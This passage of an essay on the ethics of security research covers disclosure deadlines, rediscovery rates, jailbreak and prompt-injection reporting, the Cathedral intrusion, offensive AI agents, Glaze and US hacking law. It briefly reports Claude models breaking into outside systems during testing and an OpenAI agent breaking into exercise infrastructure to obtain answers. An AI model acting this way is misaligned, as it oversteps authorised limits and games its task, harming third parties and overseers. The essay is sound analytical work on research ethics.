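At $r = 0.20$ and $t = 3$, this comes to about 22 days. If the researcher publishes after one month and the fix still takes three, the average rises to about 63 days. If the earlier deadline gets the vendor to finish in one month, the average falls to 3 days. The one-month deadline is therefore better than the three-month one as long as the fix arrives before about day 50. At $r = 0.02$, the fix would have to arrive by about day 32, so the shorter deadline makes sense only if the researcher is nearly certain that the vendor will meet it.

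These calculations probably overstate the case for early publication, because they treat one secretive attacker as at least as harmful as all the attackers who would read a published report.

Economists have built fuller models of the same choice. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* describes one by Arora, Telang and Xu in which neither instant publication nor permanent secrecy is best. Vendors are too slow without a deadline, so the best deadline is somewhat earlier than the vendor would like. Ozment complains that they didn't weigh the harm of publishing early against the risk of rediscovery. In a later model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to write, how dangerous the vulnerability is and who uses the software.

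### How often people find the same weakness

Rescorla doubted the value of looking for vulnerabilities partly because he thought rediscovery was rare. Ozment checked this in 2005 using Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which credited outside finders for 182 vulnerabilities. He confirmed from the finders' reports and emails that two or three people had independently reported 14 of them, or 7.7%. This is probably an undercount, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone. It also isn't the rediscovery rate for any particular embargo length, because Microsoft took from 43 to 758 days to patch those 14.

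*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used a much larger sample of 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these, 12.7% had reports from at least two parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that was two cases out of 57, and the project's records credit only one of the two groups that found Heartbleed, its most famous vulnerability, within days of each other.

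*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the research organisation RAND, found a far lower figure. It studied a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits, built between 2002 and 2016 for vulnerabilities that had no public fix. The median rate at which somebody else found and disclosed the same vulnerability was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years.

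The three-month figures convert to a monthly rate, $r$ in the formula, of about 0.003 for RAND's collection, 0.03 for Chrome and 0.08 for Android. These rates vary widely, but all are well below the illustrative 0.20.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies sampled different vulnerabilities. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits for private use and people who report vulnerabilities look for different kinds and use different techniques. Herr and colleagues accept that the samples differ but still think RAND's 90-day figure is too low. They point out that accurate dates were available for only about 127 of its vulnerabilities, and that nobody else can check the data.

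None of these studies could observe an attacker who found a vulnerability and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* criticizes RAND on this point, because RAND's data show how often vulnerabilities become public, not how often an adversary finds them in secret. For a researcher about to report a bug in a popular product, Herr and colleagues' figures are the better guide because they come from bugs that people reported to vendors.

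RAND's data are more useful for Rescorla's question of whether an attacker would ever find the vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart found an overlap of 40% when they treated all 14 years as one period. If $p$ is 0.4 in Rescorla's inequality, looking for vulnerabilities is worthwhile when secret attacks do more than 1.5 times as much damage as public ones. The threshold is nine times when $p$ is 0.1.

#### The rate is not constant

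Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. For Chrome, the share of vulnerabilities rediscovered was 6.9% after one month and 9.5% after three. If the rate had been constant, 9.5% after three months would mean only 3.3% after one. Cutting the embargo from three months to one would therefore have reduced the risk of rediscovery during the embargo by 2.6 percentage points, rather than the 6.2 that a constant rate would imply.

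This is probably because people find easy bugs quickly and hard ones slowly or never. The method may also contribute, since hardly anyone reports a bug after the patch is out. Either way, the formula illustrates the trade-off well but tends to exaggerate what a researcher gains by waiting one month instead of three.

#### What AI has changed

All three studies predate AI models that can find vulnerabilities, and $r$ has probably risen since. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained that its private security list was full of duplicates from "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a serious flaw in the web programming language PHP that the security firm Calif found using GPT-5.6 Sol. Another firm, Wiz, found it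 independently.

Linux kernel developers have responded with new documentation that requires people to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Torvalds thinks such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". He may be right about the ones reported to his list five times, but attackers haven't necessarily found a bug just because several researchers can.

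### Deadlines at the end of 2026

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products, and Anthropic shortened their deadlines within four days of each other in November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced Project Zero's new schedule on 13 November. Anthropic explained its reasons in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and set out its full rules in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The table compares both sets of rules with those of Transluce and OpenAI.

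| Organisation | What the rule covers | When details become public | What can change the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Vulnerabilities its researchers find | 90 days after the report, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | Seven days if attackers are already using the vulnerability |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days if high or critical and 45 otherwise (previously 90 for all) | A 14-day extension if the vendor is making progress; seven days if attackers are already using it |
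| Transluce | Security vulnerabilities in the AI systems it evaluates | Generally within 60 days | Agreement with a developer that is making a good-faith effort |
| OpenAI | Vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its own systems | On a timeline agreed with the finder once there is a fix or sufficient mitigation | OpenAI's progress on the fix |

OpenAI's rule puts the least pressure on the vendor, because the vendor decides when the waiting period before publication starts. A researcher who follows the rule can't threaten to publish, and Schneier thought that threat made private reporting work.

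*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) announced OpenAI's separate rules for flaws it finds in other companies' products, covering both open-source and commercial software. In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws that affect many products. According to Zorz, the people handling such a flaw would revisit the timeline if attackers started using it, details leaked, a public patch revealed it or work on the fix stalled. OpenAI was still asking maintainers how long the embargo should be. Changing the timeline in response to events makes sense if no single deadline suits every case, but it gives a slow vendor more room to argue for extra time.

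#### Waiting after the patch

If a vendor patched within 90 days, Project Zero's previous policy gave users another 30 to install the patch before the details were published. Silvanovich has abolished this extra time, so if a vendor patches on day 89, the details will be published a day later. She argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details creates "a false sense of secrecy".

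Anthropic hasn't gone as far. It will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Many users will still be unprotected by then. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at NIST and two universities, cites earlier work in which patches for some company software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

Silvanovich's argument is plausible, but Lbath and colleagues' own measurements don't yet support it. In a decade of public records, they found no noticeable change so far in the time between disclosure and attack. For now, Anthropic's delay probably helps somewhat against attackers who can't work from the patch alone, and it does little harm because anyone who wants protection can already install the fix.

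#### Severity

Anthropic gives vendors less time for serious vulnerabilities, while Project Zero uses one deadline for everything. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage an attacker can do but not how likely an attacker is to find the vulnerability. Figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, which it gave to Herr and colleagues, suggest that the most severe bugs are rediscovered less often. Their rediscovery rate was 16.9%, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two severity levels. On this measure alone, vendors should get more time for the most severe bugs, the opposite of Anthropic's rule.

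Anthropic's distinction is still defensible because a severe bug does more harm when someone else rediscovers it. But publishing a severe bug before there is a fix also does more harm, so the shorter deadline helps only if vendors fix those bugs first.

### Whether maintainers can keep up

A deadline can make a vendor work on one vulnerability sooner, but it doesn't give the vendor more engineers. Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share were of high or critical severity.

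The time from report to fix hasn't changed noticeably so far, which is encouraging given how many more reports there are. It also means AI hasn't yet made fixing much faster in general.

A 30-day deadline will be hard on any vendor that now takes most of its 90 days, unless it takes that long only because the deadline allows it. Some of the time goes to testing. Ozment notes that the developers of the OpenBSD operating system said they could often release security patches within hours, while Microsoft sometimes took more than a year, and suggests that much of the difference may come from the testing Microsoft has to do for commercial reasons. Nobody will know how much of the 90 days vendors need until the shorter deadlines take effect.

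Vendors that Project Zero consulted raised two further problems with a very short deadline. It could make them fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more dangerous ones reported by other people, and a vendor that thought it couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages over more than a year. Haste could also lead to worse patches. In one earlier study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

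Anthropic has still not published some serious vulnerability reports that are past its old 90-day deadline, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. Withholding the reports probably protected users, but maintainers may reasonably conclude that Anthropic's deadlines are negotiable.

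Anthropic tries to reduce maintainers' work by including a suggested patch where it can, and by agreeing on a pace before it sends one project a large number of reports. A tested patch helps an overworked volunteer much more than a shorter deadline does. But pacing can prolong secrecy, because the 30 days start when Anthropic sends the report, while the risk of rediscovery starts as soon as the vulnerability exists. A bug that waits two months in Anthropic's queue and then gets a 30-day embargo stays secret for as long as it would have under the old rule, and nobody is fixing it for most of that time.

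### How far the reasoning applies to AI models

Anthropic's new rule covers flaws that its models find in other people's software. Weaknesses that outsiders report in Claude generally come under a separate policy, so the rule doesn't set a 30-day deadline for Anthropic itself. But Anthropic gave two general reasons for the change: other people are now more likely to find the same vulnerability, and AI can help to fix it.

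The point about rediscovery applies fairly well to AI systems. Other people noticed the odd behaviour behind the ChatGPT data extraction attack before the researchers told OpenAI, and a second group independently found the method for recovering part of a model. Jailbreaks are more complicated, because if a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, an attacker may be unlikely to find the one in a given report but very likely to find another that works just as well. In that case, $r$ should be the rate at which attackers find any equivalent jailbreak, and keeping one prompt secret for three months instead of one makes little difference.

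AI's help with fixes carries over less well to weaknesses in models. A model that writes good code can repair the ordinary software around a chatbot, and perhaps help build a filter that blocks a known technique, but it can't simply rewrite the chatbot's model to remove the underlying weakness. An older version of OpenAI's bounty rules said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI has since become more willing to take reports, and its Safety Bug Bounty accepts prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent. But a company that accepts a report may not be able to fix the problem in 30 days. Ahmed and colleagues' method for extracting books still worked on some systems after 90 days.

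Anthropic's 30-day wait after a patch mostly doesn't apply to hosted AI, since users have nothing to install. It still applies when the details would help attackers target other companies' models.

If a short embargo doesn't speed up the fix, the case for it depends on whether people can protect themselves in the meantime. They often can against prompt injection. If Aim Security had published EchoLeak after 30 days, Microsoft would still have been months away from a fix, but companies could have restricted what Copilot could access. Some would have done so and others would have been attacked, so it isn't obvious that publishing early would have been better.

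When the deadline for disclosing a dangerous jailbreak passes, researchers should publish a warning that it exists, but not the method. Project Zero has already separated the two in a trial that began in July 2025. Within about a week of each report, the team announced which vendor and product it concerned and when the 90 days would run out, but gave no technical details (Willis, 2025). OpenAI has warned that even limited details can reveal a vulnerability, which is a fair concern for a small program with few places to look. But an attacker would learn almost nothing new from hearing that a leading chatbot has an unfixed jailbreak, while customers and regulators would know to ask the vendor about it.

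Thirty days seems reasonable for a flaw in the software around a model, or for a jailbreak that the developer can block with a filter. Transluce's 60-day period allows more time to test whether the filter stops variations of the jailbreak. Transluce may keep some of its attack prompts private after it publishes, to check later whether the developer has fixed the general problem or only the examples in the report.

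## Testing without permission, and whose interests count

Testing an attack can do harm before researchers decide when to publish it. Someone who tries a jailbreak on an open-weight model running on their own computer puts nobody else at risk unless they publish it, but breaking into a company's servers affects the people whose data is there, even if the intruder never tells anyone. The decisions to test and to publish therefore need separate justifications, because an important finding doesn't make the experiment behind it acceptable, and a harmless experiment can produce a result that is too dangerous to publish.

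In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, two security researchers and a moral philosopher (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) imagine an internet scan that crashes insulin pumps in hospitals. The scan takes up only one section of a long paper, and reviewers have to decide whether to reject the paper, cut that section or publish the whole paper with a note about the ethical problem. In another version, the researchers know that their scan could crash devices and run it anyway to improve their chances of publication, but by luck nothing crashes. Some consequentialists would say that they did nothing wrong, since no harm resulted. Others judge an action by its likely results, which seems much more useful here because researchers can't know beforehand whether a scan will cause harm.

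### Four principles for research on live systems

Many security researchers start from *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012), a set of ethical guidelines funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, a guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research. Ethics boards traditionally ask whether a study has human subjects, and someone probing a server can easily answer no. Under the newer guidelines, what matters is whether the research could harm people, even if nobody is studying them. There are four principles:

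- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily and with informed consent, and researchers also consider people whom the work affects without targeting them.
- Beneficence: researchers avoid harm, and systematically assess the probable harms and benefits.
- Justice: researchers share out burdens and benefits fairly, and don't pick targets arbitrarily or for convenience.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers check the law, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

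A researcher applies them by first listing everyone the test could affect. For a chatbot, the list includes the vendor, its other users, people whose details appear in the training data or in someone else's chats, and people who have never used the chatbot.

#### Other users' data

The easiest way to respect other users is to avoid their data. Parameter did this by stealing chats only from its own test accounts. The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT couldn't avoid other people's data, because the only way to learn what the model had memorised was to make it output some of it, and nobody could predict whose contact details would appear.

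*The Menlo Report* allows an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare, the research couldn't practicably be done without it, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. The extraction study could plausibly meet these conditions if the team kept the data secure and published none of the personal details. But many independent researchers and start-ups have no ethics board, so in practice they would be granting themselves the waiver.

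A vendor can sometimes consent on its users' behalf when a researcher can't practically ask them. How far that consent extends depends partly on what users have agreed to, for example in the terms of service. OpenAI could certainly let Carlini and colleagues extract part of its own models, since the secrets were its own. It is much less clear that a company can let a stranger read its customers' medical questions because they once accepted its terms. A bug bounty therefore establishes the vendor's consent much more clearly than anyone else's.

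#### Service quality and bystanders

Automated attacks use computing power that somebody pays for, and could slow the service for other users. Attacks that change the system are worse, because a researcher who poisons a live model that learns from user feedback may corrupt the answers other users receive and might not be able to undo it. Beneficence would require using a private copy if possible, starting with a small test, and knowing whom to call if something goes wrong.

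A prompt injection on a public web page can affect people with no connection to the test, because their AI agents might visit the page and follow it. A researcher can usually demonstrate the same weakness on a private page that only their own agent visits.

Researchers have misjudged this kind of risk before. Kohno and colleagues describe a team that submitted deliberately vulnerable code to open-source projects to see whether the maintainers would accept it. Neither the team nor its ethics board recognised this as research on human subjects, although the team was deceiving the maintainers without their consent. Other researchers and the open-source community condemned the experiment, and the team withdrew the paper.

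The guidelines allow researchers to take some risk. Researchers can compare it with the risks people face in ordinary use and weigh it against the benefit to society, but not against the benefit to their own careers. This is sensible, but it leaves open what to do when a test would help many people and violate the rights of a few.

### A dilemma about stolen data

Kohno and colleagues designed several cases to force this choice. In one, a company uses an AI system to match job applicants with jobs. People suspect the system of racial and gender bias, and some think attackers could manipulate it. Criminals steal the model and every past application and post everything online. A research group downloads a copy. Many applicants then ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, and the public copies disappear.

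The group could use its copy to measure the bias, look for vulnerabilities and propose remedies. It would publish nothing that identified an applicant, but it would have to keep the data in case the company challenged the results.

A consequentialist would study the data. The theft has already happened, and in the scenario the system is assumed to handle about a hundred times as many people in the future as it has so far. Some past applicants would be unhappy about the research, but far more people would get a fairer chance of a job.

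The duty-based argument, which follows Kant, leads to the opposite answer. The applicants kept their right to privacy when criminals stole their files, and they have said clearly what they want. Using their files anyway treats them merely as a means of helping others. The group can't even ask them for permission without taking their contact details from the stolen data.

Kohno and colleagues don't say which answer is right. They deliberately removed the uncertainty, so that the only disagreement left is whether a large enough benefit can justify violating somebody's rights. Real researchers usually have more options, such as sending the company invented applications or asking a regulator to audit it. If one of these would produce nearly the same knowledge, both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning favour it, which can settle many disputes about testing live systems. For example, a researcher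 may be able to prove that a chatbot leaks private conversations by using only two test accounts.

### What conferences require of authors

Academic researchers also have to satisfy reviewers. According to Kohno and colleagues, by 2023 the calls for papers of two leading security conferences, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, explicitly mentioned *The Menlo Report*. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX also required every paper to include an ethics appendix of up to one page.

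By default, the appendix had to set out how the research and its publication might affect each group of people, what the authors had done to reduce harm, and what harm remained. The authors had to justify the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it separately. Other rules applied to particular kinds of work:

- Authors who tested a live service without consent had to explain why this was necessary, and consider costs to the provider and harm to its users.
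- Authors who broke a service's terms had to have concluded that this was appropriate, though they could leave the reasons out of the paper.
- Authors who found vulnerabilities had to report them as soon as they discovered them, unless they could give convincing reasons for waiting.

Approval from a university ethics board wasn't enough, because USENIX doesn't expect such boards to understand security research well. Authors also couldn't rely on earlier researchers having done something similar. Under the guidelines, it is also unethical to foresee harm, go ahead anyway and then write about how others might avoid it. This would cover the researchers in the insulin pump example who knew that their scan was risky.

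For 2027, USENIX has made the appendix optional, though it still strongly encourages authors to include one. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask for more information. The organisers expect most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis, and want to save effort for new or serious risks. The change is reasonable if authors had been filling the page with standard phrases. But an author who overlooks a risk is unlikely to write an optional page about it, and reviewers see the paper only after the experiment is over. Most people who attack AI products also never submit a paper to a conference.

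### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of the US Department of Government Efficiency, sells AI security tools. In October 2026 the Washington Post reported that the company's AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Yildirim (2026) writes in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents exploited vulnerabilities in business software made by other companies. The agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

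#### What each side said

Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Post's story. In a draft of its report, Cathedral described a serious gap between what attackers can now do and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. It said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with best practice.

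Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Claude or the models themselves. It added that Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, not fully following the bounty rules, and not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems.

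Alex Stamos, who had defended Anthropic in the Fable dispute, reviewed the draft for the Post. 凤凰网 reports that he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He believed that connecting outside software to company systems is risky for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

#### Whether the result justified it

The argument in Cathedral's favour is that criminals don't respect the limits of a bounty programme. If the easiest way into Anthropic is through a supplier's sales software, a test confined to Anthropic's own products will miss it, as Cathedral's first few days seem to show. The intrusion led to repairs, and Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the same route.

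But Anthropic could consent only on its own behalf, not for the suppliers whose software Cathedral exploited. Its employees had presumably not agreed to let a start-up gain access to their salary information either. One version of Anthropic's bounty policy offers a discretionary $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix, so the company evidently expected some reports about other firms' products. Offering to pay for such reports does not give researchers permission to use the vulnerabilities to break in.

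Researchers also can't use a good result to decide when to exceed a programme's limits, because they don't know the result until they have exceeded them. A researcher who broke in and found nothing important would have accessed the same people's data without permission. If researchers follow the rules only when they expect to find nothing important, companies will have less reason to run these programmes. Cathedral is in a poor position to judge its own case, since a dramatic break-in is good advertising for the security tools it sells, and Anthropic has its own reasons to make the break-in sound minor.

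An exception might be justified if people faced serious danger, the vendor had ignored an ordinary report, and there was no less intrusive way to prove the vulnerability existed. Neither side's account suggests that Cathedral tried an ordinary report first. Cathedral could have stopped once it found a way in, told Anthropic and the supplier, and asked permission to continue. Most of the benefit came from showing that the route existed, and opening more files would have added little.

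If true, the accusation of incomplete disclosure is more serious than the accusation of breaking the rules. A company that doesn't know what an intruder did can't be sure what to repair or whom to warn. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the logs, but a researcher who has gone beyond the agreed limits has even more reason to hand over a complete record.

### When AI agents carry out the attack

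Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) explain in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* why keeping a complete record is harder when software makes the decisions. An ordinary scanning tool does much the same thing every time, stays within limits set by its operator, and takes some skill to use. An agent chooses its own next step, may go after things its operator never considered, and lets people with little training attempt attacks that used to require experts. Happe and colleagues think earlier tools weakened predictability, operator control or the need for skill one at a time, so the others still offered some protection.

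#### Who is responsible

Responsibility for an agent's actions could fall on the person who starts it, the people who built the tool around it, or the company that made the underlying model. Happe and colleagues suggest treating the user like someone who employs an assistant and remains responsible for what the assistant could be expected to do. This seems right for research. If Cathedral's agents went further than its staff intended, the staff would have failed to supervise them and couldn't blame the agents.

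Toolmakers are a harder case. Someone might build an attack agent with good safeguards, and a user might later swap in a much more capable model that gets around them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed that everyone who contributed to a harmful outcome bears full responsibility by default, even if nobody intended it. Happe and colleagues reply that it is unfair to blame a careful toolmaker for a problem nobody could have foreseen. This defence is good in principle, but it gets weaker every year. One attack tool's reported success rates were 16 to 25 times higher with the models released around the end of 2025, so anyone who publishes an attack agent now should expect people to run it with better models.

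During an authorised test, agents can also attack people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, Kelley reported in *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* that three Claude models had broken into outside systems during security evaluations. Kelley writes that the models had internet access by mistake, whereas Happe and colleagues describe them as breaking out of a closed test environment. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, but in both versions the testers were responsible for containing the models.

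In a similar incident at OpenAI, an agent that was supposed to solve a hacking exercise instead broke into the infrastructure behind the exercise to get the answer. The intrusion reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, security safeguards blocked its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, from helping, and staff had to switch to an open-weight model.

Having a human approve each risky step would prevent some accidents. It wouldn't stop a criminal, who can approve everything, and a tired operator may approve nearly everything too. Researchers therefore also need technical limits on which machines an agent can reach, and logs that don't depend on the agent's explanation of what it did.

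#### What researchers say about the risks

Most people who build these tools know that others could misuse them. In *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed papers on 15 prototypes. Thirteen mentioned ethics, ten had released their code or other materials, and only one mentioned an ethics board. The most common justification, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use AI.

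Some of the ethics statements don't fit the results in the same paper. One team reported that its system fully succeeded in 5 of 10 simulated networks and at least partly succeeded in 9, but played down the danger in its ethics section because the system had only a few exploits. A fifth of the papers argued that their prototype wasn't yet good enough for real attacks, which stops being true when a user switches to a better model.

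Just over half described a closed test environment, but Happe and Cito point out that this typically protects the researchers' own machines and not necessarily anyone else's. Another team tested its agent on about 50 real websites and found a vulnerability in one, but couldn't reach the site's creator. Happe and Cito reasonably ask how the team got permission to test it.

They have an interest in the subject, since they wrote several of the papers they review. In 2025 they leaned towards publishing attack tools, with human oversight as the safeguard. A year later, with Wachter, they thought the lack of reliable safeguards justified discussing limits on access to such tools, at least until defenders are better prepared.

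Agents burden people even when they attack nothing. The maintainers of cURL, a networking program used on billions of devices, ended their bounty payments in early 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-generated reports. Happe and colleagues note that only 5% of reports in 2025 were valid, down from the usual 15% or so. An unchecked report takes up the recipient's time without their consent, and researchers should count that among the harms of the experiment. Reports have since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones.

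### When the owner is not the party to protect

Researchers should usually warn and help the owner of a system such as a chatbot or a hospital's software. It is less clear that they should do the same for a government that uses a face-recognition system to identify protesters.

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney, Schneier and Siva Kumar argue that attacks on machine learning, and defences against them, have political effects. A protester might wear an adversarial pattern that prevents a camera from recognising them. Membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, could show people that a company had used their photographs without asking. A vendor that blocks these attacks makes its product more secure, but may also make dissent easier to suppress and the system harder for outsiders to investigate.

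This creates a problem for coordinated disclosure. A researcher who privately reports the protester's trick helps the vendor remove it. If the researcher publishes it instead, more protesters learn about it, but so do the police. If the trick is worth keeping, the researcher may have to tell nobody, or only the people who need it, which would normally be the least responsible option.

There are several objections to withholding a weakness in face-recognition software from its vendor. A pattern that hides a protester also hides someone stalking a former partner. The same software may unlock phones or control access to a laboratory, and somebody else may find the weakness and use it there. Researchers also have no special authority to decide which governments deserve secure software. Still, reporting every weakness to every vendor is not neutral either, because each report strengthens whoever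 controls the system.

The exception for such systems should probably be narrow. A researcher has good reason not to help the owner when the system is mainly used to violate people's rights and the fix would mostly make it better at that. If the system has many ordinary uses, withholding the report leaves all its ordinary users exposed to help a few people, who might lose the benefit at any time. Albert and colleagues look for guidance in efforts to protect human rights from the commercial spyware industry, where the customer is often the threat. A company that sells surveillance tools can't reasonably expect the same free help from researchers as a company whose product protects its users.

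### The dispute over Glaze

Researchers sometimes attack a tool that the weaker party relies on. Fawkes, from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago, makes small changes to photographs before people post them, so that face-recognition models trained on them learn the wrong features. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong, Carlini and Tramèr showed that this protection could fail. Users alter a picture once, but the altered picture has to fool every model that anyone builds later. Someone who wants to recognise them can save the picture and wait for better technology.

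Zhao's group used a similar idea to help artists. People can train an image generator on a few of an artist's works and then produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze, released in 2023, makes changes to an artwork that are hard to see but are meant to make a model learn a different style. Glaze is technically an attack on AI models, but artists use it to defend themselves.

In June 2024, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr published *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools against simple methods that mostly relied on existing image-processing software, and asked people to judge the resulting imitations. They concluded that all the tools gave artists a false sense of security. They told the toolmakers before publication and also released their code.

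The team could run this research on its own computers without touching a live service or a stranger's private data, so the ethical question was almost entirely about publication. The Cathedral case is close to the opposite. There, finding the problem was useful, but people objected to how it was found.

#### The toolmakers' complaint and Carlini's defence

Zhao criticised Carlini in messages on a public Discord server, and Carlini answered in an essay called *Why I attack*. The complaint is a strong one, because artists had few other ways to protect their work, and the people best placed to exploit the research were those who wanted to imitate them. Code can also help an unskilled imitator who would never have read the paper. An imperfect tool may still be worth having if it makes imitation harder, just as a bicycle lock is useful even though a determined thief can cut it. The Glaze team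 released a new version intended to resist the attack.

Carlini argues that an attack only reveals a weakness the defence already had, and that people are better off learning about it from researchers than from someone who wants to hurt them. An artist who trusts Glaze may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. That artist is worse off than one who knows the risk, and can't correct the mistake later, because other people may already have copies.

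For the same reason, a long embargo would have achieved little. An update to Glaze can protect new pictures, but it can't change copies people have already downloaded. While the researchers waited, artists would have kept posting work with protection the researchers knew was unreliable. Zhao's team had warned users that future methods might overcome Glaze. That warning supports Carlini's point, but it also makes the charge of false security somewhat less fair.

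Publishing the result was therefore justified. Releasing the code is harder to defend, because artists didn't need it to understand the warning. But the code let other researchers check the finding and test new tools, and it probably helped imitators only a little, since the methods were simple and mostly available already. Artists had the most to lose, and a plain explanation of which of their pictures were at risk and what they could still do would have been more useful to them than an academic paper.

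#### Later attacks

In 2025, Foerster and colleagues went further with LightShed, a method for detecting and removing this kind of protection. It recognised pictures treated with Nightshade, another tool from Zhao's group, with 99.98% accuracy. Nightshade is meant to damage models that train on an artist's work without permission. Its makers say they want to make using unlicensed pictures costly enough that paying for a licence becomes attractive.

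LightShed makes that aim harder to achieve, since a company that can clean pictures cheaply has less reason to pay for them. It also suggests that silence from Hönig and colleagues would not have protected artists for long. But artists relied on these tools because they had already lost control of their pictures, not because they misunderstood computer security, and hearing that the tools were weak didn't give that control back. Hönig and colleagues rightly urged people to develop protections that don't depend on technology, but an artist who can install Glaze in an afternoon can't change copyright law.

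## What anti-hacking, copyright and contract law allow

Hönig and colleagues attacked Glaze on their own computers and didn't need anyone's permission. A researcher who tests a hosted chatbot uses someone else's computers, under terms they accepted when they opened the account. Most of the relevant laws are older than chatbots. How they apply tends to depend much more on whether the researcher had permission than on whether the research was worth doing, so they can prohibit an ethical test and allow a reckless one.

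### How US law defines unauthorised access

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from the 1980s. Its central offence is to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to "exceed authorized access", and obtain information by doing so. Courts apply the law to almost any computer connected to the internet. A second provision covers anyone who intentionally damages a computer by knowingly sending code or commands. Prosecutors can bring charges under either provision, and victims can sue.

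The phrase "exceeds authorized access" caused most of the trouble for researchers, who usually have a valid account. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) explain in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* that appeals courts had split four to three over its meaning. Four courts held that people exceeded their access if they used it for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaching a policy or terms of service. The other three held that people did so only if they got past a technical barrier.

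The Supreme Court largely settled this in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It overturned the conviction of a police officer who had searched a police database in return for money, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a user exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of the system, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits or only technology can.

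A company can also revoke access that it once allowed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that this access was unauthorised, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords. A researcher who opens a second account to finish an experiment after a vendor has banned them may be in much the same position. The ban could therefore matter more under the CFAA than the breach of terms that led to it.

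In August 2026 the same court considered who accesses a computer when an AI agent does the work. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), it lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's agent from visiting Amazon for customers, because the customer was accessing Amazon's computers. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, welcomed this as a technically sensible reading of "access". The ruling is preliminary and courts in other regions needn't follow it, but it should somewhat reassure people who publish attack tools and never run them on anyone else's system. Those who start an attack agent are more exposed, since a court may well treat the agent's access as theirs.

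### Applying the test to attacks on AI

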